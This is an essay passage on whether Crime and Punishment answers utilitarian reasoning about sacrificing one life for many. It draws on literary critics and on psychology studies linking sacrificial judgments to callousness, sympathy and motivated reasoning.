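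Her main example is Dickens's *Hard Times*. A teacher asks Sissy Jupe, a girl from a circus, what she thinks of a town of a million people where only twenty-five starve to death in the streets each year. Sissy answers that it must be just as hard on those who starve, however many others there are. The teacher tells her she is wrong, but Bentham would have sided with Sissy, because he would count twenty-five deaths as twenty-five deaths, whatever percentage of the town they were. The scene is an objection to taking comfort in percentages, as Raskolnikov notices himself doing on the boulevard. It leaves open whether twenty-five deaths could outweigh one.

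Richard Posner, an American judge, objected in *Against Ethical Criticism* (1997) that Nussbaum picks novels whose morals she already accepts. A utilitarian might add that novels distort our sympathies as well as enlarge them, because they make us care most about the few people they describe at length. In *Crime and Punishment*, however, this effect helps both sides. The chapters about the Marmeladovs show what poverty does to the kind of people the student wants to save. Readers who have seen Katerina Ivanovna cough blood while her children go hungry will find it harder to dismiss the hundred lives as an abstraction.

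A novel may also test whether anyone could live by a theory. A utilitarian can reply that a theory about which acts are right might be true even if people can't bear to follow it. But the student's plan needs someone who can murder an old woman and then patiently distribute her money among strangers. If hardly anyone can do both, his unstated premise that the killer would carry out the whole plan fails. Raskolnikov makes it easy to believe that such people are rare, but he is only one fictional character.

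### Whose argument is it?

Since no character answers the student directly, readers have to work out Dostoevsky's answer themselves. Scanlan's *The Case against Rational Egoism in Dostoevsky’s Notes from Underground* explains why this is hard. Dostoevsky attacked the radicals in his own voice in letters, notebooks and diaries, but he also argued against them in fiction, where it is unclear how far his narrators and characters speak for him. His longest attack on rational egoism, in *Notes from Underground*, comes from one of his least likeable characters.

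Joseph Frank reads *Notes from Underground* as satire. In his view, the Underground Man accepts the radicals' premises intellectually but can't live with what they imply, and so behaves irrationally. Scanlan observes that a logical person who rejected the implications would reject the premises too. Frank can still treat Dostoevsky as a consistent opponent of the theory, because an author can use a confused character to mock the ideas that confused him.

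*Crime and Punishment* contains at least two possible answers to utilitarian arithmetic. When Sonya asks who made her a judge, she denies that anyone has the right to kill for the greater good. Razumihin makes a claim about human nature when he complains that socialists want to organise people mathematically, though "the soul won't obey the rules of mechanics" (Part III, chapter 5). These are different arguments, because Sonya could be right even if Razumihin is wrong.

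Evdokimova and Golstein (2016), in *Dostoevsky Beyond Dostoevsky*, also warn against mistaking a character's voice for the author's, but they find a consistent attitude behind the voices. They say Dostoevsky had a particular distaste for axioms, in ethics as well as mathematics. Victor Hugo had written in 1852 that millions of votes could not make two and two equal five, and that justice has its axioms just as geometry does. Evdokimova and Golstein think Dostoevsky would have agreed that votes can't settle such questions but rejected the idea that justice has axioms. If so, he had a reason to explore a moral question through one man's story rather than deduce the answer from a principle.

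Which of these arguments was Dostoevsky's own matters to a biographer, but a utilitarian has to answer both.

### Three claims

Readers may take the novel to show that utilitarianism is false, that people who reason like the student deceive themselves, or that this kind of reasoning leads to contempt for others.

One novel can suggest whether calculating leads to self-deception or contempt, but it can't establish the answer, because this is a question about how people behave. Even if calculating leads to both, utilitarianism could still be true, since whether it is true is a moral question. Its supporters would, however, have one more reason to follow Hare.

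Psychologists have collected evidence on all three claims. In the studies below, researchers asked ordinary people, mostly students and paid online volunteers, what they thought about imaginary deaths. None of the studies examined killers.

### Is the reader's horror only a gut reaction?

The moral argument depends on the reader's judgement that the murder was wrong. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that people who refuse to sacrifice one person for several are usually acting on quick emotion, while those who accept the sacrifice reason more carefully. If he is right, a utilitarian might discount the reader's horror.

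Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019), in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, tested part of this in three studies with 970 people. In the first, they told 263 participants to rely either on emotion or on reason, then asked them to rate their agreement with nine moral statements from 1 to 7. Average support for harming some people to help others was 4.27 among those told to reason and 3.54 among those told to rely on emotion. Support for helping everyone impartially hardly differed between the groups.

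Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined published experiments with a total of 14,003 participants. The experimenters had tried to change how carefully people thought about sacrificial dilemmas, for example by hurrying them. The overall effect was in the direction Greene predicted but was not statistically significant. This gives a utilitarian little reason to dismiss the reader's judgement as unthinking, and even a quick judgement can be correct.

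### Does counting lives go with contempt?

*The mismeasure of morals* (Bartels and Pizarro, 2011) seems to support Dostoevsky. The researchers gave 208 undergraduates personality questionnaires and fourteen dilemmas, including the man on the footbridge and Nielsen's explorers in the cave. Students who were more willing to sacrifice one person scored higher on psychopathic traits, such as callousness and low empathy (a correlation of .38), on Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to others (.35), and on the feeling that life is meaningless (.21).

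Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. For psychopathic traits this is about 14%, so most of the differences between students were unrelated to those traits. The students were also ordinary students, and their scores didn't amount to a diagnosis.

The result on meaninglessness is the closest to the tavern scene. Bartels and Pizarro suspected that someone who sees no meaning in life might treat killing one to save five as a simple "math problem", much as the student does when he says the old woman has no idea what she is living for. But the link almost disappeared when they controlled for gender, the wish to make a good impression and the other traits.

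They stress that their results can't show whether utilitarianism is correct, since the character of a theory's supporters doesn't settle whether it is true. Someone might want to push a man off a bridge because they like the idea, whether or not it saves anybody. Paytas (2014), in *Sometimes Psychopaths get it Right*, defends utilitarianism more directly. He criticises the study's methods and denies that we should distrust an answer because antisocial people are the most likely to give it.

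Later work suggests that callous people are not especially concerned with totals. Someone may accept a sacrifice because he wants the best result or because he doesn't much mind breaking a rule against killing, and in an ordinary dilemma both motives lead to the same answer. Researchers can separate them by varying whether the harmful act does more good than harm. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of such studies, reports that people with stronger psychopathic traits consistently care less about moral rules. In several samples they also cared less about consequences, but not in others.

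In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017), Kahane, Everett and colleagues argued that the dilemmas measure only willingness to harm and miss the impartial concern for everyone that is the core of utilitarianism. They wrote 94 statements, asked eleven philosophers to review them, tested 77 on 960 people, and kept nine for their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Four concern harm, such as the statement that it is right to harm an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others. Five concern impartial help, such as the statement that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do others a great deal of good.

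They then gave the scale to another 282 people, along with other questionnaires. The table shows some of the correlations.

| Other measure | Willingness to harm | Impartial concern |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | .30 | .09 (not significant) |
| Sympathy for others | −.16 | .33 |
| Feeling close to all humanity | −.19 | .33 |
| Share of an imaginary $100 bonus given to charity | .03 (not significant) | .40 |

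The bottom row counts against the student's assumption that a person who is willing to kill for the good of others will also spend the money on them. In this sample, willingness to harm for a good cause was almost unrelated to generosity, even with imaginary money. The upper rows are more favorable to utilitarians, because they link the theory's central ideal with sympathy.

The two halves of the scale, impartial concern and willingness to harm, had a correlation of only .14 in this group. *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, a study of a French version, also found more support for impartial concern, with an average of 4.10, than for willingness to harm, with 3.19. But among 81 academics and graduate students in moral philosophy, Kahane and colleagues found a correlation of .75. This may be partly because they deliberately recruited from institutes that lean towards utilitarianism and from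 others that oppose it. Still, people who have thought the theory through seem much more likely to accept or reject it as a whole, so findings about the general public may not apply to them.

These studies measure traits and opinions only once, so they can't show that the arithmetic causes contempt. Callous people may find the arithmetic easier to accept. To test Dostoevsky's suspicion, researchers would have to measure people's attitudes, have some of them spend months making decisions by adding up lives, and then measure everyone again.

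### Do people use the sum as an excuse?

Eric Luis Uhlmann and colleagues came closer to testing self-deception in *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles* (2009). They asked students whether it was right to push one man to his death to save a hundred musicians. In one version, the man was called Chip Ellsworth III and the musicians belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. In the other, he was Tyrone Payton and they belonged to the New York Philharmonic. The names suggested the men's race. Politically liberal students were readier to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone, although the ratio was a hundred to one in both cases. They seem to have used the arithmetic more willingly when they liked the result.

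People's judgments about sacrificing someone also depend on how they view that person's character. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, a 2024 article, reports that participants were more willing to sacrifice a guilty person than an innocent one. In a statistical model of their answers, the difference came from weaker reluctance to cause harm, with no change in concern for the result. In the novel, the student in the tavern tells the officer about the pawnbroker's interest rates and her cruelty to Lizaveta before he begins his calculation.
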